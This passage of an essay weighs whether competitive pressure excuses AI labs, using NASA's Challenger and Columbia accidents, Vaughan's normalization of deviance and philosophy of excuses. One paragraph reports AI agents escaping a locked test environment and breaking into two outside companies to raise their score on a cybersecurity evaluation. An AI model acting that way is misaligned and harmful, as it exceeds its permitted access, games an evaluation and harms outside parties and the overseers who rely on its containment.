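# Is competition an excuse? Schedule pressure at NASA and race pressure in AI labs

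## The question, and the two accidents behind it

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of these labs have warned for years that the technology could do catastrophic harm. Part of their usual answer for why they keep building it is that if one lab slows down, its rivals will not. Race pressure is the pressure on a lab to move faster or take fewer precautions because rivals may get ahead. Investigators of two space shuttle accidents faced a similar problem with schedule pressure, which is pressure to meet launch dates or output targets that competes with safety work. NASA's managers had worked under it for years, but it was unclear how much of their conduct it explained and whether explaining the conduct excused it.

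Anthropic had just dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training any model for which it could not guarantee proper safeguards when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the labs' position in an interview with TIME. Stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", he said, and unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They also thought no lab could ease off alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

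Critics reply that the labs chose to race. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks worse. Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and applied the point to Amodei himself. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the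 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the harsher charge that some people at AI labs call the race inevitable and conclude that they may as well join in and enjoy it.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986. All seven people aboard died: Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Judith Resnik, Ellison Onizuka, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. An executive order of 3 February set up the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right solid rocket motor, where seals that included rubber O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. The morning was cold, and engineers at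 Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing Rick Husband, William McCool, Michael Anderson, Kalpana Chawla, David Brown, Laurel Clark and Ilan Ramon. During the launch, 81.7 seconds in, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's structure until the shuttle went out of control. The 13-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board investigated for nearly seven months. Its *Executive Summary* says the report gives organisational causes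 as much weight as the foam. Those causes include schedule pressure, years of tight resources, and a habit of relying on past success instead of testing.

Critics of the labs understandably cite these cases. NASA employed very capable people who cared about safety, and some of its contractors' engineers saw the danger, but the launch went ahead. The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter to the pressures on the shuttle programme and judged that the need to launch on time "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA had gradually come to accept a known fault because earlier flights had survived it, a process she named the normalization of deviance. Lee Pike (2025), in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?*, observes that NASA overhauled its safety culture only after the deaths, during a grounding of more than two years.

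Frontier AI has had no accident on that scale, but it has had a near miss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei wrote that people could easily dismiss the episode because nobody was hurt, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. The episode resembles the shuttle flights that came home with damaged O-rings.

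Some writers use NASA's history to argue that an organisation can resist competition. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground test in 1967, NASA stopped and redesigned the spacecraft in the middle of the race to the moon. The forum post *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* emphasises this decision and contrasts it with a Soviet programme that pressed on after its failures and lost. The contrast is overstated, because the Soviet Union also halted crewed flights for about eighteen months after Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 that same year. If anything, this weakens the lesson, because the two pauses overlapped and so the episode is a poor test of what a lab would face if it stopped while everyone else carried on.

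The shuttle comparison has a similar limit. NASA set its own launch schedule and, as the Rogers Commission found, failed to provide the resources to meet it. NASA could have published a slower schedule. An AI lab can slow its own work but cannot control its rivals' pace. How much that difference matters morally depends on what we are asking about the people in charge.

### Explaining, justifying, excusing, answering

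Suppose a delivery company schedules a route so tightly that no driver could finish on time without speeding. One driver goes 45 miles an hour past houses in a 30 zone. When a neighbour complains, the driver replies that the company sets the times.

This explanation may be entirely correct. It accounts for the driver's speed and predicts that a replacement on the same route would speed too. But it doesn't settle whether the driver is to blame. Impossible delivery times would explain the speeding equally well whether the driver was reckless, desperate or blameless, and a sociologist could establish the connection without deciding which.

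To justify the speeding, the driver would have to say more, such as that the van carried insulin a patient needed within the hour and there was no safer way to get it there. To excuse it, the driver might admit that speeding there was wrong but say that a third late delivery would have meant being fired with the rent due. The classic treatment of this difference is J. L. Austin's lecture "A Plea for Excuses" (1956). Austin says that a person who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while a person who excuses it admits that it was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility, or sometimes any. He adds that few excuses clear a person completely. Most leave the person guilty of something less serious, as is probably true of the driver with the rent due.

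The line between justification and excuse is harder to draw than the two examples suggest. Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both exculpate, unlike a defence such as diplomatic immunity, which may spare a speeding diplomat the fine but has no bearing on whether the diplomat did wrong. She adds that it has proven difficult to agree on what separates the two. If the threat to the driver were bad enough, such as the loss of the family's home, some people would stop saying "wrong but understandable" and start saying that a few minutes at 45 on an empty street was permissible. Competition can similarly serve as an excuse or a justification, depending on how grave the speaker thinks the alternative is.

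Answerability is also a separate matter. A person is answerable for an act if others can properly demand their reasons for it, whether or not blame follows. The philosopher Angela Smith, in "Responsibility as Answerability" (2015), treats openness to such demands as the core of moral responsibility. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff argues in *Answering for Crime* (2007) that a defendant who pleads a justification or an excuse accepts that there is something to answer for, and disputes only whether condemnation should follow. If the van's accelerator had jammed, the driver could reject the neighbour's question, because there would have been no decision to give reasons for. But "The company sets the times" is an answer to the question, and the neighbour may find it good or bad. The employer also has to answer for setting those times, and a good excuse for the driver tends to make the employer's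 position worse.

Kaplan's claim that stopping would help no one is a justification, because it defends continuing as reasonable rather than conceding that Anthropic did wrong under pressure. It holds only if stopping really would have achieved nothing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more like someone pleading necessity when he said in September 2026, as Curi and colleagues reported, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But he went on to say that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. That is a reason for preferring to continue, which implies that pausing was possible. The nearest thing to a real excuse came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning about the danger, said that no plan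 yet existed for making superintelligent systems safe, and added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Trying one's best can make a person less blameworthy without making the act right.

If anything, Amodei has ruled out the excuse that there was no choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds and holds that its risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. Someone who believes this can still argue that the lab chose well, but would find it much harder to argue that nobody should ask whether it did.

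### Structural risk

Much of the recent argument over competition and AI draws on an idea from a short essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and interactions, which can occur even if nobody misuses anything and every system works as designed. Their historical example is the disputed theory that Europe's railways helped bring on the First World War. On this theory, the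 trains ran as they should, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so even states acting defensively had reason to move early.

The essay's important claim is about what would happen if one agent behaved differently. With misuse or an accident, changing the behaviour of one person, the malicious user or the careless engineer, could greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

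The delivery firm example would fit if the firm based each week's delivery times on the previous week's fastest runs. The streets would become more dangerous every month, even though no driver meant any harm and no van was defective. A driver who slowed down would hurt their own prospects and change very little else. This is roughly how the labs describe their own situation. Unlike an avalanche, though, this situation involves decisions, because somebody chose the rule for setting the times and each driver's fast run adds to the pressure on the others. One driver's contribution is negligible among two hundred, but it may not be among four or five, which is closer to the number of companies at the front of AI development. With so few, the assumption that one agent's restraint changes nothing needs evidence in each case.

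Critics distrust the category of structural risk because it can obscure people's decisions. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger complained that the word "accident" excuses developers, since it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion under the post that "structural" seemed worse in this respect. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric but still thought that structural risk was often the better description of reality. He feared that without the term, people would conclude that developers merely need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that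 push them towards less caution.

Both worries seem justified, and the essay's main example shows why. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The structural account is informative, since better engineers might well have done the same under those pressures, but these engineers still disabled a brake on purpose, for reasons they could have stated. For cases like this, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and clear legal liability, which change everyone's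 incentives by settling in advance which companies and people will have to answer for the harm.

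## How NASA's launch schedules put pressure on safety decisions

The pressure on the Uber engineers was recent and came from competitors' cars and a new chief executive. NASA's went back years and involved many more people. Before each accident, someone decided to turn a political promise into a target, to turn that target into a timetable, and to let the timetable limit how long engineers could spend on a fault.

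### From a promise to 24 flights a year

The Rogers Commission noted that NASA had advertised the shuttle from the start as a vehicle that would make space operations "routine and economical". Both goals depended on flying often. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put the programme's fixed costs at about $1.2 billion a year and the added cost of each flight at around $60 million. A flight therefore cost about $210 million at eight flights a year, and would cost about $110 million at 24. NASA had promised its customers lower prices, so it had a strong reason to fly more. But the committee pointed out that a lower cost per flight did not make the programme cheaper, since the total bill rose with every launch, from about $1.7 billion at eight flights a year to $2.6 billion at 24.

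The White House adopted NASA's promise. On 4 July 1982, the day the shuttle completed its fourth and last test flight, President Ronald Reagan announced that it would be the country's primary launch system for both national security and civil government missions. The first priority was to make it "fully operational and cost-effective". Two months earlier, NASA's administrator, James Beggs, had told senators that the agency still had to complete the shuttle's development. By September 1983, Beggs was using the claim that "the Shuttle is now operational" to help make the case for NASA's next big project, a space station.

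NASA lowered its flight targets over the years, but they stayed well above the number of flights it flew. One early plan called for a launch every week. In 1976 NASA predicted 49 flights for fiscal year 1984 and 58 for 1985. By August 1983, six weeks before fiscal 1984 began, it was planning nine and twelve, but it flew only four and eight, respectively. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990, which was also the target in White House launch policy.

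NASA could have published a schedule with fewer flights, as it had several times before. The White House could have moved some payloads to other rockets, and Congress could have paid for the staff and equipment that 24 flights required. The House committee conceded that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure and had largely failed to see how their policy was affecting safety.

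### The strain before Challenger

The shuttle flew nine missions in 1985, and NASA scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that nine had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed 15.

Crew training came last in the preparation for a flight, so earlier delays cut into it. Astronauts trained in two ageing simulators, which could support at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA planned to improve them but had spread the little money available over ten years. Crews were forecast to have less and less time to train in the spring and summer of 1986. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that for the first time somebody would have had to "stand up and say we have got to slip the launch".

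Overtime at Kennedy Space Center, where crews prepared the shuttles, reached almost 28 percent in some directorates. The average for the main processing contract was lower, but rose from 5.3 percent in April 1984 to 13.9 percent in January 1986. One team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in the four weeks around the accident. On 6 January 1986, minutes before a planned launch, operators accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the external tank. They had been at their console for eleven hours, on their third 12-hour night shift, and investigators named fatigue as a major factor. The countdown stopped 31 seconds before liftoff. If it had continued, according to the House committee, the mission might not have reached orbit.

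Spare parts ran short because NASA's managers had repeatedly put off buying them so they could spend the money on things they thought more urgent. In October 1985 the orbiter programme needed $285.3 million for logistics, and budget cuts took away $83.3 million of it. Technicians therefore took parts from one shuttle to use in another. Challenger needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them came from other orbiters.

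Most of these figures concern problems that were still ahead. The worst of the training shortage threatened crews due to fly after Challenger, and the commission found that missing parts had not seriously disrupted any launch schedule up to then. None of these problems caused the O-rings to fail, but the flight rate left NASA little time to learn about the O-rings from one flight before the next. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, and nine days before Challenger's launch, technicians finished inspecting the previous mission's boosters and found erosion on an O-ring in the same kind of joint that would fail on Challenger. The finding came too late for the formal process, though a lower-level review had access to it the day before liftoff.

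The House committee drew a more direct connection, concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". Without that pressure, it said, NASA might have stopped flying months earlier to redesign the joint, or at least to understand it. Nobody can prove this, but it fits how NASA handled the joint. The agency knew of the problem and chose a 27-month repair programme during which the shuttle would keep flying. Even so, the committee held that the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had the information and never suggested grounding the fleet.

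The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA's own officials had decided to launch Challenger without outside pressure. Rumours after the accident claimed that officials had wanted the shuttle in orbit for a live link during Reagan's State of the Union address, but the commission took sworn statements from everyone involved in the decision and found no such plan. If the 1982 policy contributed to the decision, it did so through the habits and workload it had created by 1986.

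### How a date changes a standard

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, described how this can happen without anyone ordering it. Engineers begin with strict criteria for certifying that a vehicle is safe to fly, but when launches come quickly, they often cannot finish the work needed to meet those criteria in time. If the launch is not postponed, the criteria have to change. Feynman wrote that "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered" so that flights can still be certified on schedule. He put the resulting chance of failure at around one percent.

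The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes this passage and calls the parallels with Columbia striking. The mechanism is hard to spot from inside because each change comes with an argument that may sound reasonable on its own. An organisation can follow its procedures faithfully and still become less safe if the people running them can adjust what counts as passing.

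### A fixed date for Node 2

By the time of the second accident, NASA had lost its main rival, the Soviet Union, but schedule pressure had returned, so such pressure can evidently arise without a competitor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced some of the agency's difficulties to the loss of that rivalry, without which NASA could not win larger budgets in the 1990s. Its leaders kept every major programme and looked for savings instead of cutting one, and over a decade the shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power.

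When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, the International Space Station was $4 billion over its projected budget. The new administration limited the station to a reduced design called "U.S. Core Complete". The last American piece would be Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan could connect their laboratories. A task force on the station's finances then suggested saving money by limiting the shuttle to four flights a year. NASA accepted, and its shuttle office calculated that at this rate it could launch Node 2 by 19 February 2004.

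The date therefore came from NASA's own planning, within a limit that others had proposed. By all accounts it was realistic at first, and managers assumed that they could move it if necessary. It became harder to change because the White House tied it to a review of NASA's performance. Thomas Young, who chaired the task force, had proposed that the government judge that performance after two years before deciding whether the station could grow any further. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, adopted the idea for the administration and said that it put the burden of proof on NASA. The board wrote that the White House and Congress had put the agency "on probation".

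A week later Bush nominated O'Keefe to run NASA. O'Keefe had endorsed the test from outside the agency. Now he had to make sure NASA passed it, and he was also the person best placed to ask for more time. In 2002 the task force itself warned of "significant risk" in the Node 2 schedule. The board found that NASA's new management dismissed such doubts.

Delays soon used up the slack in the schedule. Station parts had to go up in a set order, so one late flight delayed the ones after it, and in the summer of 2002 technical problems grounded the whole fleet. To meet the date, NASA now had to prepare and launch ten flights in under 16 months, four of them in the last five months. The board compared this to the workload just before the Challenger accident.

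Headquarters sent managers a screen saver with a clock counting down to 19 February 2004. Employees found it funny because they thought the date was impossible. O'Keefe received monthly briefings, and usually more than half the slides were about the number of spare days left before Node 2. To recover days, managers scheduled work over the holidays, planned a third shift, reduced some testing at Kennedy and relaxed requirements for structural inspections. They also skipped or deferred some tests that had previously been required.

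In December 2002 the programme managers responsible for meeting the launch target reported to O'Keefe that they expected to miss it. Their summary gave the most probable launch date as between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the target was still 19 February. O'Keefe could have changed the target at that meeting, or asked the White House to accept a later one.

### The foam loss on STS-112

On 7 October 2002, the shuttle Atlantis, on mission STS-112, lost a piece of foam about a foot long from the left bipod ramp of its external tank. The foam hit one of the boosters and left a dent four inches wide and three inches deep. Three months later, foam from the same part of Columbia's tank struck that shuttle.

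Once NASA managers classed an event as an "in-flight anomaly", somebody had to resolve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier loss of foam from the ramp this way, except for two that it failed to notice. The group that analysed launch photographs recommended classing the latest loss the same way.

The panel that made the decision, chaired by the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation. Instead, it assigned the team responsible for the tank an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. The team had until 5 December to report, but the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA would fly two more missions before the team had to explain the foam loss.

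If managers had classified the foam loss as an anomaly, NASA would have had to resolve it before the November launch. A delay past early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond an agreed limit of 180 days, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. At the readiness review on 31 October, a presenter argued for flying anyway. He told managers that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong, and that experienced workers had applied the foam, which had no bearing on whether it would fall off again. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The Columbia board later found seven foam losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's own, on the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

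The participants changed only how they described the foam, from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk". They thereby acknowledged that it was dangerous, but the new description did not require anyone to do anything about it. The case for launching Columbia was even weaker. Programme rules required discussion of unresolved anomalies but not of unresolved actions, and the documents from Columbia's readiness review contain no discussion of the October foam loss.

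It is less clear how much the date contributed to this. The board wrote that the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision, and elsewhere only that it may have. A competing explanation, based on Vaughan's normalization of deviance, is that managers had simply grown used to foam. The timing partly supports this, because standards had begun to loosen long before Node 2 mattered. In 1992 NASA for the first time launched a shuttle while the foam anomaly from an earlier flight was still open. But the October decision went further by not opening an anomaly at all, at a time when the schedule had no room for one. Both factors probably played a part, since managers who already thought foam was harmless would have seen little reason to miss an important date over it.

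Managers appear to have been thinking about the schedule during Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, emailed Dittemore about the October argument, writing that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and neither had questioned the argument there. The board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam that hit Columbia concerned the next launch, for which she also had responsibilities, rather than what to do for the crew in orbit.

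### Managers who felt no pressure

Members of NASA's upper management firmly denied to the board that there had been undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date. The workforce described intense pressure, and some employees had begun to worry about safety. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that managers denied schedule pressure "to a person" and that workers just as unanimously said it existed.

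The board agreed with the workforce, and the documents support its conclusion. NASA sent out a countdown clock and cut tests to save days, so it was under schedule pressure regardless of what its managers remember feeling.

The managers who said they felt no schedule pressure may have been sincere. Cowing explains that NASA often works towards a date that people already doubt, to see how close they can get, and then moves it. A manager who expects to move the date may see it as a planning tool, but an employee whose boss wants three more days cut from the schedule doesn't have that reassurance. The board also heard that staff were praised for every day they saved and that nobody wanted to be the one to say the date could not be met, so bad news would have been slow to reach senior managers. One worker suspected that the schedule affected decisions "subconsciously", even when people did not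 want it to. If that is right, a manager's report of having felt no pressure is weak evidence that there was none.

### Which pressures came from outside

NASA could not remove some of the pressure. Reagan's policy made the country depend on the shuttle, so flying it less often would delay satellite launches. The White House and Congress set NASA's budget, and in 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any overspending on the space station come out of the money for human spaceflight, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA also had two space probes to launch in May 1986, and if it missed the window it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again.

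NASA created much of the schedule pressure itself. In the rush to launch the two probes, it went without safety improvements to the rocket stages that would carry them, then set aside more than $75 million for improvements after Challenger. It let customers change their launch dates and never charged the penalties it could have. After an aborted launch in 1984, it moved a commercial payload onto the next flight, and the three or four flights after that all slipped. "We did that. We did not have to," Harold Draughon, a manager at Johnson Space Center, told the Rogers Commission. That same year, NASA volunteered to rescue two stranded satellites for the insurance companies that owned them. The rescue succeeded, but it took up people and money that the regular programme needed. In 2002, NASA also sent out the countdown clock and avoided formally classifying the foam loss as an anomaly.

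The two schedule targets that did the most damage are harder to attribute to either NASA or outside pressure alone, because NASA faced real outside demands but helped shape them. It encouraged the first by promising frequent flights, and the White House built a national policy on that promise. Two decades later, the White House demanded proof that NASA could keep to a schedule, and NASA supplied the date by which it would be judged.

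Both targets turned out to be adjustable. In August 1986 Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites. By October, after a White House review, NASA was planning six flights for its first year back and no more than 16 annually in later years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Flight Set for Feb. 18, 1988; 16 a Year Possible*. After Columbia, O'Keefe said that everyone at the agency needed to know the schedule was flexible. NASA's leaders could have asked for a slower schedule before either accident. In 1985 they would probably have lost customers, and in 2002 they might have lost the larger station they hoped to build.

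## Whether a structural explanation of Challenger clears its managers

NASA's leaders had years to reconsider the launch schedule, but the people who decided whether Challenger's boosters were fit to fly had one evening. On 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast for Florida, 34 people at three sites discussed the next morning's launch by telephone. Whether the managers among them did wrong depends on what happened during that call and on what they had come to believe about the boosters before it.

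### The teleconference

*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard about the forecast that day and gave themselves until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time to prepare. Crews at Kennedy would start fuelling the shuttle at about 12:30 a.m., and if NASA cancelled after that, they would have to drain the tank, which was slow and expensive. To save time, the engineers divided up the charts and faxed each one as soon as it was ready. Nobody checked the full set, and some of the people writing the final recommendation had not seen the data.

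Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F because the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, had been at that temperature and had caused the worst O-ring damage up to then. They feared that cold, stiff rubber would respond too slowly to seal the joint at ignition. But their charts included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and showed damage on the warmest launch, at 75°F. Thiokol had used some of the same charts before to argue that it was safe to fly.

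NASA's booster managers at Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the recommendation. According to testimony before the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy had a point, since a 53-degree limit would have applied to every later winter launch and the charts were inconsistent. But he was speaking to a company that depended on NASA's business.

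Thiokol's managers asked for a break and muted the line. Roger Boisjoly, the company's O-ring specialist, and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again against launching, but had no new data. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching.

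When the line reopened, Thiokol's managers announced that they had reassessed the data and changed their advice. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. The people in Alabama and Florida therefore did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that the others had expected a cancellation. During the break, Marshall's top decision-maker had been listing the people to call to stop the launch.

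### The charge of misconduct

Many people concluded from the Rogers Commission's report that managers had known the launch was dangerous and had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. The record seemed to support this. In 1985 NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it before every remaining flight. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had apparently called the joint's design "unacceptable" in 1977, and Boisjoly had warned of a "catastrophe" in 1985. Mulloy and his superior never told the officials in charge of the launch about the telephone argument.

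Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she originally chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct. Thirteen months into the project, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's rules and found that the managers had followed the rules.

The other evidence began to look different too. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was a signed exception granted after that review. A NASA procedure from 1981 required engineers to assess the remaining risks of every part in terms of "acceptable risk." Feynman had been astonished to find those words in the booster files and had compared the launches to Russian roulette. Ray wrote in his memo that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable, and he later helped change it. "Catastrophe" was an official category that covered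 more than 700 shuttle parts.

Vaughan also found that fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. She points out that managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She concluded that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

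The evidence about waivers is strong, because it comes from documents that NASA wrote before anyone had to defend the Challenger launch. Her treatment of Boisjoly's memo is less convincing. He wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and said that people would die, which goes beyond a routine risk classification. But he addressed the memo to Lund, at his own company, so it shows little about what NASA's managers knew. It does show that Lund had read a plain warning six months before he overrode Boisjoly.

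### How a damaged O-ring became normal

Vaughan's defence of the managers relies less on that evening than on the years before it, when NASA's managers and Thiokol's engineers repeatedly agreed that the joint was fit to fly. Vaughan found that they followed the same five steps each time. When a booster came back damaged, they treated the damage as a possible sign of danger. They officially recorded the increased risk. They then reviewed the evidence by examining the parts, running tests and calculating how much damage the joint could withstand. Based on this review, they formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

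The weakness was in the standard the engineers used. They had originally expected no damage. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by about a twentieth of an inch. Tests later indicated that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, so the team accepted erosion within that margin. By early 1985 gas was getting past the first ring in some joints, and the team reasoned that the second would hold. On a flight that April, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed and gas eroded the second. This led to the launch constraint and then to the waivers.

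Each time, the team compared new damage with the damage it had already accepted. If a team allows ten percent more damage at each review than at the last, its tolerance will more than double after eight reviews, even though nobody proposed doubling it.

The warnings were also harder to read then than they are now. According to Columbia Magazine, engineers could not monitor the O-rings during a flight, so they learned only from recovered boosters. After a damaged flight, they would find a cause, such as a piece of lint, and fix it, and the next few flights would look fine. The damage in January 1985 followed three nights at around 20°F, which they thought unlikely to recur. By the middle of that year they were finding erosion after every flight. But they had recently adopted a new way of seating the rings that they expected to cause more erosion, so they took the damage as proof that they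 understood the joint.

People outside the booster team could have stopped this, and Vaughan attributes their failure to do so to "structural secrecy". She means that the way an organisation divides work and passes on information can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing it. Everyone who mattered at NASA knew about the O-ring damage. But engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packs of charts, while the top level got the same material in two pages and ten minutes. Money also affected what people paid attention to. One booster manager told Vaughan that faulty parachutes took up far more of the working day than the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

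Vaughan's explanation is persuasive partly because the drift she describes looks like good engineering. People who build a new kind of vehicle have to revise their expectations as evidence comes in, and a team that stopped for every surprise would never fly. But the booster team also needed to compare each new result with the original standard, not just with the previous result, and any participant in a readiness review could have asked for that comparison. Vaughan explains how capable people drifted into danger, but this doesn't settle whether they should have noticed.

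### Power, and Boisjoly's objection

Charles Perrow, a fellow sociologist, was one of Vaughan's sharpest critics, even though his own theory excuses many of the people involved in accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off others and operators have little time or slack to recover. Small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and only in hindsight is it clear what the operators should have done. Perrow put space missions in this class. But Challenger's joint was a known weak point, and engineers who knew it well had objected to the launch the night before.

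In the afterword to the 1999 edition, Perrow argued that the launch was an exercise of organisational power and that a cultural explanation misses this. The private discussion at Thiokol supports him. Vaughan herself writes that the administrator who led it knew little about the technology. The engineers had no part in the final decision, and the managers reversed the recommendation not to launch without any new data. The Rogers Commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer".

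Vaughan thinks the most important use of power came years before the launch, when the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders set the shuttle's budget and goals. Perrow looks at the people who gave the orders in January 1986. His explanation works better for the evening before the launch but less well for the earlier flights, when the engineers who later opposed the launch had themselves recommended flying.

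Boisjoly objected on more personal grounds. Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and he was the only one to dispute her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had already told the Rogers Commission that the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally a contractor had to show that it was safe to launch, but that night, he said, Thiokol's engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not.

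The culture made dissent difficult but not impossible. Boisjoly had much the same training as the managers and worked to the same deadlines, and he still saw the danger and argued against the launch. But he had accepted the joint as an official risk on earlier flights, and he too stayed silent when the teleconference resumed. If the culture had determined what everyone did, he would deserve no credit for objecting, and the managers would deserve no blame for overruling him.

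Much of the ethical literature on the case tries to show that individuals were still responsible in this way. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Russell Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, 1989) argues that nobody can fully understand the accident without considering its ethics, and that confusion about where an organisation's responsibility ends and a person's begins helped to cause it. In "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis argues that Lund had no right to take off the engineering hat, because he held his position to provide an engineer's judgment and engineers' professional codes put public safety first. This criticism does not depend on whether Lund broke a NASA rule.

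### Blame without a broken rule

Even if nobody knowingly broke a rule, someone may still be to blame. A driver who looks away from the road and hits a cyclist may have meant no harm and noticed no danger, but we still blame the driver for not noticing. This is negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.

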